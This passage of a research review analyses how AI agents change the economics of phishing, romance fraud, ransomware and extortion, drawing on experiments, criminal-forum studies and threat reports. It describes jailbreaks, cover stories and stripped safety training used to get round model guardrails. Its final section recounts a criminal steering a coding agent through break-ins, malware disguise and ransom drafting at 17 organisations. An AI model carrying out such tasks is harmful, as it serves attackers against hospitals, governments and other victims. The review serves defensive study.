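Anderson and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for such shortages. *Silicon Den* considers six aspects of a criminal business, which the schoolboy's fraud can illustrate:

- Preconditions are what must exist before the crime is possible. He needed search advertising and a shop that people trusted.
- Barriers to entry keep newcomers out. Here there were hardly any.
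- Routes to scale are ways to grow. He could have bought more advertisements or copied more shops.
- Bottlenecks slow that growth. His was probably accounts that could take in money without attracting notice.
- Weak defenders are people who could stop the crime but don't, or do so late. Customers complained, but the arrest came four months after the site appeared.
- Saturation is the point at which more attempts bring little more profit. He stopped long before he reached it.

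Light Blue Touchpaper adds that criminals can't raise money from investors, so they must pay for new tools out of profits. A crime that needs a lot of money up front will therefore spread slowly, even if it would be profitable later.

*Plug and Prey?*, a study of underground markets by van Wegberg and colleagues, examines which parts of a cybercrime suppliers sell as standard goods and which they do not. A part that many criminals want but nobody sells cheaply is a good candidate for the step that limits the crime.

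### Predicting what an agent changes

*Silicon Den* describes a crime as it currently exists. The procedure below combines it with the crime scripts described earlier to predict what happens when criminals get an AI agent.

1. Write out the crime script, and note what each step uses up. It may be hours, skill or money, or something scarcer, such as a bank account in a real person's name.
2. Estimate how many crimes a month could pass through each step if all the others were free. The lowest number marks the limiting step, which caps the crime however fast the rest runs.
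3. Decide whether an agent can supply what that step lacks. Agents can supply text, code, patience and a good deal of technical skill. They can't supply bank accounts, willing buyers or victims with savings.
4. If the agent can help, raise that step's number and look for the new lowest one. The gap between the old and new limits is the growth to expect.
5. Check whether the lower cost makes it worth attacking people whom criminals used to ignore.
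6. Allow for the responses of defenders, rival criminals and victims.

The estimates in the second step will usually be rough, but how the steps rank often matters more than the exact numbers. If a crew can write 10,000 messages a day but launder only two payments, it doesn't need precise figures to see that laundering is the limit.

### Two calculations

The figures in both of these calculations are invented. Suppose a fraud takes a crew 100 hours, and an agent can do 60 of those hours' work 20 times faster. The 60 hours shrink to 3, the other 40 stay as they were, and the fraud now takes 43 hours. In general terms:

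speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/20) ≈ 2.3

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. If the agent did its share instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 2.5, because the 40 hours of human work would remain. If the agent got no faster but could do 90% of the work, the speed-up would rise to almost 7. So even if agents write malware or messages 20 times faster, how much they speed up a crime depends on how much of the work is writing.

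Now suppose the crew can launder only 40 transfers a month, like the earlier phishing crew that was short of mules. It completes 40 frauds a month whether it finds 50 victims or 5,000.

The right calculation depends on whether the people an agent replaces can do the remaining work. If laundering needs only labour, the crew can retrain its translators as launderers and the number of frauds will rise. But if laundering needs bank accounts that nobody will lend, extra staff make no difference.

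### When rare victims become worth finding

Both calculations assume that the crew targets the same sort of victim as before. Cormac Herley, who with Florêncio argued that mules limit password theft, drops this assumption in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). His model describes a fraudster who faces a large population in which a few people would pay and most never would. The fraudster can't be sure who is who, and every approach to someone who won't pay is wasted.

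Let d be the share of people who would pay, whom Herley calls viable. The fraudster correctly picks out a share t of them, and mistakenly picks out a share f of everyone else. A successful approach gains G and a wasted one costs C. The attack makes money when the expected gains exceed the expected waste:

d × t × G > (1 − d) × f × C

which rearranges to

d/(1 − d) > (f/t) × (C/G)

If f/t is 0.1, a viable person is ten times as likely as anyone else to be picked. With a gain of £2,000 and a cost of £20 per wasted approach, perhaps for two hours of chatting, the right-hand side is 0.001, so the fraud pays if about one person in 1,000 is viable. If an agent cuts that cost to £0.20, one in about 100,000 is enough. In a city of a million people, the fraudster would then need ten potential victims instead of 1,000. Frauds that work only on people in an unusual situation, such as waiting for a particular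 kind of visa, would start to pay.

The formula also explains why scammers send absurd emails about a fortune in West Africa, the puzzle in Herley's title. The absurdity drives away everyone but the most gullible, which keeps f low and makes the people who reply worth the fraudster's time. Once an approach costs £0.20, the fraudster no longer needs the absurdity. Even with no sorting (f/t = 1), the fraud is profitable if one person in 10,000 is viable, which is an easier condition than the £20 fraudster faces with good sorting. If agents have made persuasion cheap, implausible scam messages should become rarer.

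In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue that human-run scams are limited by the work of talking people into paying, and that plenty of people reply to the first email. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that, as a general rule, criminals who prey on internet users need either scalable attacks or an efficient way of finding viable targets. Agents might lower the cost of attacks so much that finding viable targets efficiently matters much less.

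This is the best argument that lower costs can change the kind of crime. If the threshold falls a hundredfold, criminals will have different victims, which counts as a transformation under the third of the four questions. But the formula leaves out limits on laundering, so it shows which victims become worth attacking, not how many a crew can rob.

### Tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to break-ins. Attackers have had to choose between spending months on one bank and doing the same simple thing to a million home computers. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files because almost everyone wants them back, even though a particular victim might pay more to protect something else, such as a secret. Finding out what each victim would pay most to protect used to take a person hours.

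Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find sensitive personal information in email, using about half a million messages to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave the model one employee's mail at a time and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. Without being told to look for affairs, it correctly identified a trader who was having one with a colleague. Going through all the mail this way would cost several thousand dollars.

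That was too expensive for most blackmailers. If searching 150 people's mailboxes cost $3,000, each mailbox cost $20. A blackmailer who found one usable secret among them would have to make more than $3,000 from it to profit. At a hundredth of the price, anything over $30 would be enough. Prices have fallen that far before. In another of the Enron tests, a small model, GPT-4o mini, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

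The researchers also had a model read the code of 200 browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. Attackers rarely bother with such software, and neither do people who look for flaws to get them fixed. The model reported 54 extensions as vulnerable. It was right about 19, and three of the flaws were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which the researchers judged too much for so few potential victims. The larger burden was checking all 54 reports by hand, which they expected future models to do. In 2026, the NCSC observed agents that search exhaustively and cost little to run, which suggests that finding such flaws has become much cheaper.

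Carlini and colleagues add that mistakes matter less to criminals than to most users of AI. If 10% of attempts fail and nobody notices, the attacker loses about 10% of the takings. But the researchers acknowledge that when an attacker sends a false message from a hijacked account to the owner's colleagues, one suspicious colleague can warn the owner and end the whole attack.

In another test, of cash-out, a model with control of a logged-in session at a large international bank filled in a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. In practice the money would not have left the account, because the model had automated everything except the limiting step, a second confirmation that the bank asks for whenever a customer pays someone new.

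### Experiments with phishing emails

The first studies of AI-written phishing measured little beyond cost. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that a criminal could produce 1,000 personalised messages in under two hours for $10. Nobody received the messages, so the study did not show whether they would have worked.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, recruited mostly through universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants at random into four groups. The first group received ordinary spam, and 12% clicked on the link. The second received a message written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an agent searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and then wrote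 an email based on it, and 54% clicked. The fourth received similar emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited, and 56% clicked. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment gives convincing evidence that all three kinds of targeted email drew more clicks than ordinary spam, but it could not have detected a moderate difference between the agent and the experts.

The researchers did the agent's job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per person, while the agent cost about four cents per person. To estimate profits, they assumed that each victim brings in $136. They had no criminal data on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they used 2.35%, a figure from legitimate online marketing. On these assumptions, each agent-written email brings in about $1.72 on average. After subtracting the cost of the phisher's time at an average Russian wage, they estimate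 that the agent makes about $95 an hour and the human expert loses $2.

The human figure is too low. The calculation counts half an hour of work for every recipient, but all 25 people in the experiment's expert group got the same message, an invitation to join a research project. That works out to 72 seconds per person, and at that rate the expert would earn about $80 an hour. Heiding and colleagues say that one message would not suit a larger and more varied group. They are surely right, which means the agent's advantage is with targets who have little in common. For a university department or a firm's accounts staff, a human with a well-chosen story does nearly as well.

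The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues say. On their figures, it takes about 79 emails to find one paying victim. With the invented limit of 40 laundered transfers a month, the crew would reach its limit after some 3,160 emails, or 53 hours of work, and further emails that month would earn nothing. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building the tool at $16,120, and the crew would need to email about 10,200 people to recover it. That would yield 129 paying victims, whose payments would take more than three months to launder.

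*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing a phishing email based on the target's public social media at $0.002 to $0.004. *Engineered Persuasion* describes earlier findings on how well such messages persuade people as mixed, and notes that a wrong or unusual workplace detail can give the fraud away. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) predicted that fully automated personal messages would succeed 66% of the time, but a year later Heiding and colleagues, an overlapping team, found a rate of 54%.

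### A week of conversation

AI agents should help romance fraud more than phishing, because romance fraud consists mostly of conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates hold thousands of trafficked workers and force them to befriend strangers online. Most interviewees were survivors of that trafficking, and 30 had held senior or specialist jobs.

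The work has three stages. Workers first contact people in bulk, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number. They then spend weeks or months building trust with those who reply. Finally, senior staff take over and steer the victim to a fake investment site, which a compound can buy for little more than $200. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages.

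The compounds also sort their victims much as Herley's model predicts. Workers must find out a person's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, and managers then decide whether to continue. The compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If conversation cost almost nothing, there would be less reason to drop them.

The researchers tested whether an agent could build that trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an agent. The volunteers reported more trust in the agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the agent asked, compared with about four (18%) when the human did.

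Several features of the test favour the agent. The human partners were amateurs doing the job as part of their normal duties, while real scammers have months of practice. The agent and the humans recommended different apps, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and ten of the 32 who started dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the test shows that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week without most people detecting it, which is a large part of the compounds' work.

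If the 87% of staff work 87% of the hours, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of almost 6 for an agent that is 20 times faster, and no agent could raise it above 7.7. That is a large gain by the standards of most crimes. The remaining 13% of staff, who close the deals, launder the money and run the compound, would then limit the speed-up. The insiders all described the last stage as too delicate for anyone but senior specialists, and Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing it.

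So far the compounds have automated only part of this work. All 34 people interviewed after mid-2024 said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. Nobody reported an agent that ran the trust-building stage alone. The insiders' main explanation was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Model prices have been falling, and police raids on the compounds make forced labour riskier, so cost may not hold back automation for long.

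Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful text, flagged 97.6% of a set of artificial tax-scam dialogues but none of the romance-scam ones. Until money comes up, a romance scam reads like a friendly conversation between two people.

### Saturation, suspicion and supervision

Herley's model also shows why more attempts do not bring proportionally more victims. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in the share of viable people can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold, because the fraudster must become so selective that they reject most viable people too. Fraud itself lowers the share, since someone who has lost their savings has nothing left to take and may warn their friends. If fifty crews use similar agents on the same population, each will keep contacting people the others have already robbed or alerted. Making each approach cheaper delays this limit but can't remove it, because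 there is only so much money to steal.

Warier victims make only a modest difference. If publicity about AI scams halved the fraudster's chance of picking out a viable person, the £0.20 fraudster in the formula would need one viable person in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. Publicity would have to cut that chance a hundredfold to cancel the whole fall in cost. However, people may be better at detecting agents than the romance experiment implies. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it may also mean that people can detect a machine when they have a reason to suspect one.

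Automatic filters could do more to limit phishing than wary victims. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If every mailbox had such a filter, the average agent-written email would bring in less than 5 cents instead of $1.72. Each email costs about 14 cents for the model, the sending address and a minute of the phisher's time, so the campaign would lose money. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often the filter would block real mail, and a criminal could try messages against the same model before sending them.

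The minute of human supervision accounts for 9 of those 14 cents, even at Russian wages. Clicks were 2 percentage points higher in the group whose emails a person checked, but the checks cut the estimated profit from $95 an hour to about $37. A phisher does better to skip them and let some bad emails go out. At the 2026 cost of writing an email, an unsupervised campaign might even survive the filter.

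The scam compounds treat the last stage of a romance fraud differently because a mistake there can waste weeks of work on a single victim. Ransomware crews have a similar reason to watch an agent closely once it is inside a large company, since a mistake could alert the defenders and lose the crew a ransom of millions. Agents will probably run unsupervised first in crimes where each attempt is worth little.

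### Four crimes compared

The table applies the procedure to four crimes, using evidence from this and earlier sections. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Crime | Limiting step | Can an agent help with it? | Next limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for bank logins | Moving the money out through mules | Hardly | Banks' payment checks | Better messages and richer victims, but few more thefts |
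| Romance fraud | Weeks of conversation with each victim | Yes, once it costs less than forced labour | Senior staff who close the deal; laundering | Several times more victims, including poorer ones |
| Ransomware | Skilled work inside each victim's network | Yes, increasingly | Victims willing to pay; attention from police | More attacks, with smaller organisations worth extorting |
| Denial of service | Customers who want to pay for an attack | No | Upkeep of the service, which an agent could do | Steadier services at similar volume |

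The limiting step is clearest for denial of service. Collier and Clayton describe an attack on the British Labour Party's website before the 2019 election as the kind that anyone can buy for a few pounds, so price and skill deter almost nobody. An agent could take over the tedious upkeep of attack services that *Crime is boring* describes. Each service might then last longer, but the number of people who want to use one to settle a grudge or win a game would not change.

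The phishing row depends on bank theft still needing mules. If fraudsters use the stolen login to learn about the customer and then talk the customer into sending the money, the crime becomes authorised push payment fraud. Much of the effort in that fraud is conversation, which agents can help with. The fraudsters would still need mules, but if they are short of accounts, a victim who makes ten payments of £2,000 is worth more to them than a stolen password that the bank blocks after one payment.

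Ransomware's limiting step is the hardest to identify, because it isn't clear whether crews are short of skilled intruders or of victims who will pay. The two cases should look different in the records. If skilled intruders are scarce, cheap agents should increase both the number of attacks and the total ransom paid, while the average payment falls as crews turn to smaller firms. If willing victims are scarce, attacks will rise while the total paid stays roughly flat.

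## What criminals say about AI on their own forums

The comparison of four crimes suggested that AI agents help most with conversation and least with moving money. If so, the people committing those crimes should have noticed. Many of them swap advice on forums that anyone can join, and researchers have archived the posts for years. The posts are imperfect evidence, because members boast, advertise and keep secrets, and some are undercover investigators. But they are the closest thing to a record of what ordinary offenders tried, what disappointed them and what they would pay for.

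### How researchers read 97,895 threads

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept each matching thread whole and dropped threads started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, which was too many to read. Many had little to do with AI, since the search words included "model".

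The researchers first sorted the threads with a topic model, which converts each thread into a list of numbers, gives similar numbers to threads with similar meanings, and groups threads whose numbers are close. This produced 122 topics, 11 of which the researchers judged to be about AI, and a leftover group for threads that fitted nowhere. As a check, they looked at six boards devoted to AI and found that 43.7% of the threads on those boards were in the leftover group. The model is a reasonable guide to when interest in a subject rose or fell, but a poor one to how much interest there was.

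To find out what people were saying, two researchers closely read 3,203 threads, chosen in three ways:

- 300 at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 at random from across the model's topics
- 2,603 that a language model on the researchers' own machine had picked out as being about vibe coding

The language model also labeled each thread by topic. Two labels were most relevant here, one for AI changing how someone worked and one for AI helping them over a barrier. The model applied them to 244 and 106 threads. When the researchers read the threads, they found that about 80% of the model's picks were relevant but almost all had the wrong label, so they kept the threads and dropped the labels. A trial on 100 threads had looked acceptable, but it contained fewer than five examples of the two labels.

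The finding that novices gained little rests on two people's reading rather than a count. The selected discussions were long, detailed ones about coding, and Hughes and colleagues say these would have been "wholly misleading" on their own. The random samples contained much more spam, bots and petty fraud. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions, which makes it less likely that the small random samples missed something common.

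### Coding, spam and romance scams

Members who could already program found chatbots useful. One spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies. When members used AI to work on criminal software, it helped with general programming but not with anything specific to malware. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a chatbot discovering a new vulnerability or making malware harder to detect.

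Novices gained much less, because they could not tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next, and because the forums already offered ready-made scripts. After one member posted a method for hiding malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a threat analyst facing such work could finish the day's job in an hour. Newcomers also wanted company, and Hughes and colleagues argue that people learn crime from other people and that a chatbot can't replace belonging to a group.

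AI caught on most in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so need volume. Search spammers fill websites with text to climb Google's results and collect advertising money. One forum member described copying listings of local doctors and using a model to turn each one into sentences, which produced hundreds of pages. People who run fake social media accounts used models to make the accounts behave less repetitively, because platforms look for repetition. Others sold AI-written ebooks. These schemes might earn a few hundred dollars a week, and most still took a lot of manual editing.

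The romance scammers on these forums are small operators, unlike the scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Some let a model chat with many victims at once. Others used faked images and cloned voices to be more convincing to a few victims, or to pass the identity checks on new accounts. Members warned that a difficult question could reveal to a victim that they were talking to a model.

Hardly anyone discussed using agents to run a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues found nobody selling automation for setting up servers, running booters, managing botnets or cashing out, although booter operators had complained about some of this dull upkeep.

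Members did complain about saturation. Search spammers blamed falling income on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by generating more pages, which reduced the return on each one. Romance scammers said lonely people now talked to chatbots and the rest suspected everyone of being a machine. In Herley's model, AI had cut the cost of each approach but also the share of people worth approaching. Some scammers went back to real conversation, and one member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise this and charge more. These are the members' own explanations for earning less, and nobody has tested them.

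### WormGPT and its imitators

The best-known "Dark AI" products are WormGPT and FraudGPT. Sellers advertise such products as chatbots without guardrails, often claiming to have retrained them on hacking material. Most forum discussion of Dark AI consisted of requests for free access, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with it. The apparent makers of one much-publicised product withdrew it and complained about the press. They said it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a small, freely available model and that anyone could do the same.

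The source code of another such service has since leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts from the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the code and found an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. The model summarised public articles about security, and the advertised virus-writing and network-scanning features did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

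Interest in Dark AI has declined since early 2024, as forum members turned to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a mainstream model's guardrails. Hughes and colleagues regard the long threads about Dark AI mainly as a shared pastime, like buying hacking gear to feel part of the scene. But Dark AI did attract users, and a 2026 breach of WormGPT exposed the details of roughly 19,000 of them, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026).

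### After January 2026

Coding assistants became ordinary on the forums from January 2026, at about the same time as in legitimate software firms. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to 10 July, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The sample grew by about 77,000 threads in seven months, roughly four times as many per month as before, though some of these may be older threads that gained a matching post.

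Forum members mostly used Claude, Anthropic's model, for the ordinary programming that any business needs. Novices still complained that they got nothing usable, and far more people complained about AI-built projects that had become too tangled to maintain. Software had become easier to write, but customers were no easier to find, and a common kind of post announced a finished product and then lamented that nobody would buy it. In one typical thread about money, members mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

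Agents also began to appear, mostly for administration, maintenance and running bots. Members bought and sold "skills", packaged instructions for an agent to do a particular job. They talked more about racks of mobile phones and rented home internet connections, which make automated accounts look like separate people.

Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a similar turning point. The security firm Halcyon looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five markets, and saw posts mentioning AI tools rise from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Most of what was for sale was stolen or jailbroken accounts, priced from 10 cents. Sellers also offered an AI call centre in 25 languages, with background office noise. Hughes and colleagues could not find a trade in agents that run criminal services, but there is one in software that talks to victims, and conversation is the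 step where agents should help fraudsters most.

Hughes and colleagues raise another possibility, that layoffs caused by AI could push skilled developers into fraud. This would change who commits the crimes, even if the crimes stayed the same. Many forum members worried about losing programming work to AI, but so far the idea is a conjecture based on their posts.

### A study of more selective forums

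Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined a much smaller set of conversations from January to July 2025. An AI search tool from Flare, the security company where Paquette works, returned 12,707 threads from the company's collection. The researchers read summaries of them all and kept 163, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They excluded threads about pornographic imagery or supposedly automatic crypto profits, as well as bare lists of AI tools. Almost half of the 163 threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which admit members by invitation or after vetting.

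They organised what they read using the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, people hear about an innovation, form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, use it, and then keep it or give it up. Innovators, about 2.5% of the population, adopt first, followed by early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards. Plotted over time, the total number of users forms an S-shaped curve. An innovation spreads faster if people can try it cheaply and see others benefit from it.

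Criminals find it hard to tell whether AI is helping others, because successful offenders keep quiet, sellers exaggerate and buyers suspect a trap. Dupont and colleagues add "change retardants" to the theory to cover influences that slow adoption, such as rumours, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures. They conclude that in the first half of 2025 criminal use of AI was still "experimental curiosity", confined to a small core of innovators.

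Forum members most often discussed misusing mainstream products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads that discussed legal tools, and the Chinese model DeepSeek in 17. In the threads about criminal tools, members named 27 products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. The new ideas mostly concerned fraud. Members discussed chatbots that would coach call-centre scammers or negotiate with ransomware victims. One seller offered software that would phone victims, talk like a person and ask for one-time passcodes. Getting the passcode is the step in card fraud that now requires a convincing conversation. An experienced member wrote that good malware still needed expert knowledge, but wondered whether they were just trying to protect their own job.

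Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the material, and half of these were doubts that it was much use for hacking. Members also complained about AI-written posts, and some warned that a criminal AI service could secretly pass its users' stolen data to its owner. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could exploit this distrust by flooding the forums with fake products.

The researchers rated 39.9% of the conversations as showing little technical knowledge and 31.9% as showing a high level. Exploit.in opened a section for AI in March 2025 because members asked for one. Experts were still arguing about what AI was good for, which suggests that a lack of skill doesn't fully explain the disappointment on open forums.

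### Do guardrails hold criminals back?

Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails keep casual misuse from growing by adding effort, cost and uncertainty. They don't claim that guardrails can stop a determined offender.

The main evidence from Hughes and colleagues is that jailbreaks soon stop working. Early ones were easy to find, but since late 2024 forum members have complained that working jailbreaks are hard to find and usually last a week or a few days. In 2026 the methods became more elaborate. Members who ran open models on their own machines found them slower and much weaker. Some forum sellers also charged $1 a picture for fake nude images of real women. Few people would have paid that if any chatbot had made the images on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work.

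Monitoring can deter criminals from using a model even when it would comply with their requests. Dupont and colleagues found a consensus among forum members that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. One member advised treating every new chat as a summons to the police station. Small obstacles also put off many customers of booter (DDoS-for-hire) services, so it is plausible that they deter some criminals from using AI.

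But most of the uses that caught on, such as building websites, translating messages and writing ebooks, need no jailbreak, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse them. Novices also failed with Dark AI, which was supposed to have no guardrails, so refusals can't be their only obstacle. The Dark AI products they tried were built on weak models, so offenders had to choose between a capable model that might refuse and a less capable one that would comply. Guardrails are most useful while offenders face that choice.

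Better open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remove it. The analysts cited by Kommersant estimate that these models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If so, criminals should be able to download a model as good as the closed models of January 2026 between June 2026 and February 2027. Pogorelec reports that the security firm Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models such as DeepSeek rose sharply. Some members were removing the models' safety training themselves.

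Unofficial access to closed models is also cheap. Bitsight found one reseller advertising both commercial and open-weight models for around ten cents per million tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge. ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Google's analysts saw discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replaced banned accounts for free. Providers evidently ban accounts often enough for buyers to want a guarantee, but a ban costs the seller little. The evidence that guardrails work is therefore stronger for casual offenders in 2024 and 2025 than for organised ones now.

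### Twenty-two million discussions

Security companies describe the same forums very differently. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security firm Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million "illicit discussions" about AI in the first half of 2026 and concluded that criminals had moved from experimenting with AI to using it in attacks. Hughes and colleagues, who read threads from the same months, call adoption "non-transformative".

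Part of the difference comes from what each side counts. Flare gathers about 150,000 posts a day from forums and markets, or some 27 million in six months, on every subject. Most of Flashpoint's 22 million discussions of AI must therefore come from elsewhere, probably chat messages. Flare collected more than 240 million Telegram messages in November 2025. If Flashpoint's collection is similar in size, its 22 million discussions would be less than 2% of the six-month total.

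A keyword search also counts jokes, adverts, links to news stories and posts written by chatbots. After reading the results, Dupont and colleagues kept only about 1.3% of the threads that Flare's search had found, although they excluded some of the rest as outside their subject. A count also can't show why interest changes. Talk about Dark AI fell because the products disappointed people, but Hughes and colleagues think talk about generating articles with AI fell because the methods worked and members had less to ask.

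Counts are more informative when reported with a total and the stage of the crime they relate to. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched posts from February 2018 to January 2026 on nine fraud and hacking boards on Dread, a dark web forum, and grouped the boards by stage of the crime.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
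| Getting stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacking banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The laundering board had five mentions of AI, compared with about 117 if people there had mentioned it as often as those on the hacking board. That gap would be expected if agents can do little to help with cash-out. But the search terms were mostly product names and technical words, so the count would miss a post that said only "the bot". Sundriyal and colleagues also can't tell whether the low figures reflect a real limit, a delay, or a reluctance to discuss such work in public.

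### What silence can show

Professional gangs may not post on forums at all. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that members who discover something valuable have good reason to keep it to themselves, and many conversations have moved to Telegram or private groups. Flashpoint says that criminals increasingly run AI models on their own machines and no longer rely on public communities to develop tools.

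Hughes and colleagues reply that a discovery that worked would leave traces. Cybercriminals have long sold tools, guides and technical help, and a member could gain customers and status by showing a repeatable method. If AI had transformed the closed groups, adaptations and services should have reached the open forums by now. The researchers had seen no such market by mid-2026, and apart from a few widely reported attacks, they found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

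This argument works well for tools that are hard to build or use, since those are the ones people pay for help with. It is weaker where a legal product already does the job. Hughes and colleagues describe members asking for AI bots that could browse online marketplaces and being told to use the AI companies' own agents. No criminal market for these bots developed because nobody needed one. Similarly, no criminal market would develop for agents that run a booter service if ordinary agents became good enough to do it.

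The missing market may also have begun to appear. Pogorelec reports that Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering an autonomous hacking tool. The buyer supplies stolen access to AI models, a budget and a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. A single advert does not establish that a market exists, and the tool looks for weaknesses but leaves the rest of the work to the buyer. But together with the trade in agent skills, it is the sort of evidence Hughes and colleagues said they would expect to see.

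Forum discussion of a crime can fall while the crime itself increases. Mentions of ransomware on the 16 forums Bitsight tracked fell by 49% between February and August 2026, which Bitsight attributes partly to police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Gibson reports that Flashpoint counted 6,256 ransomware victims in the first half of the year, 45% more than in the same months of 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but the drop in mentions clearly didn't reflect a drop in attacks.

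## What documented attacks and banned accounts show

When a criminal runs an agent on an AI company's model, the company can read the instructions and the commands that follow. Security firms see the commands that reach the victim's computers. Since August 2025, both have described real attacks, and these cases are the best argument that agents transform cybercrime.

### Seventeen organisations in a month

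Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing, and the agent helped at every stage:

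1. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and sorted the results by country.
2. During break-ins, it gathered passwords and looked for the most important servers.
3. It disguised malicious programs so that security software would not recognise them.
4. It extracted and sorted the victims' files, from patient records to bank details.
5. It used each victim's own finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the note.

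The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, as some ransomware gangs already did. Demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and victims had two or three days to pay.

A capable intruder with existing tools could have broken in and copied the files, though probably not at 17 organisations in a month. Using an agent to set the ransom is closer to something new, and resembles the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had predicted. The agent drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or threatening the individuals named in the data.

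The organisation of the crime also changed, because one person did work that a ransomware gang divides between its core group and affiliates. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole team. But it reports no payments, so although the case shows that one person can steal as a gang does, it doesn't show that one person can get victims to pay as a gang can.

### Remote workers and a ransomware seller

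The same report covers a long-running fraud in which North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Their salaries fund the state, and the FBI puts the income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The regime used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy.

Anthropic believes AI has removed this limit. The workers seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help, yet reportedly kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already holding a job. Building website interfaces made up 61% of their activity, other programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and server-side programming 3%.

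If that is right, the offence is the same, but people who previously lacked the ability can now commit it. The percentages are weak evidence for this, since trained programmers also use AI for most of these tasks, especially if they secretly hold several jobs at once. The workers' questions are better evidence. Anthropic's reconstructed examples include how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiling emoticon means. A worker still has to pass as somebody else and find a way to receive the salary.

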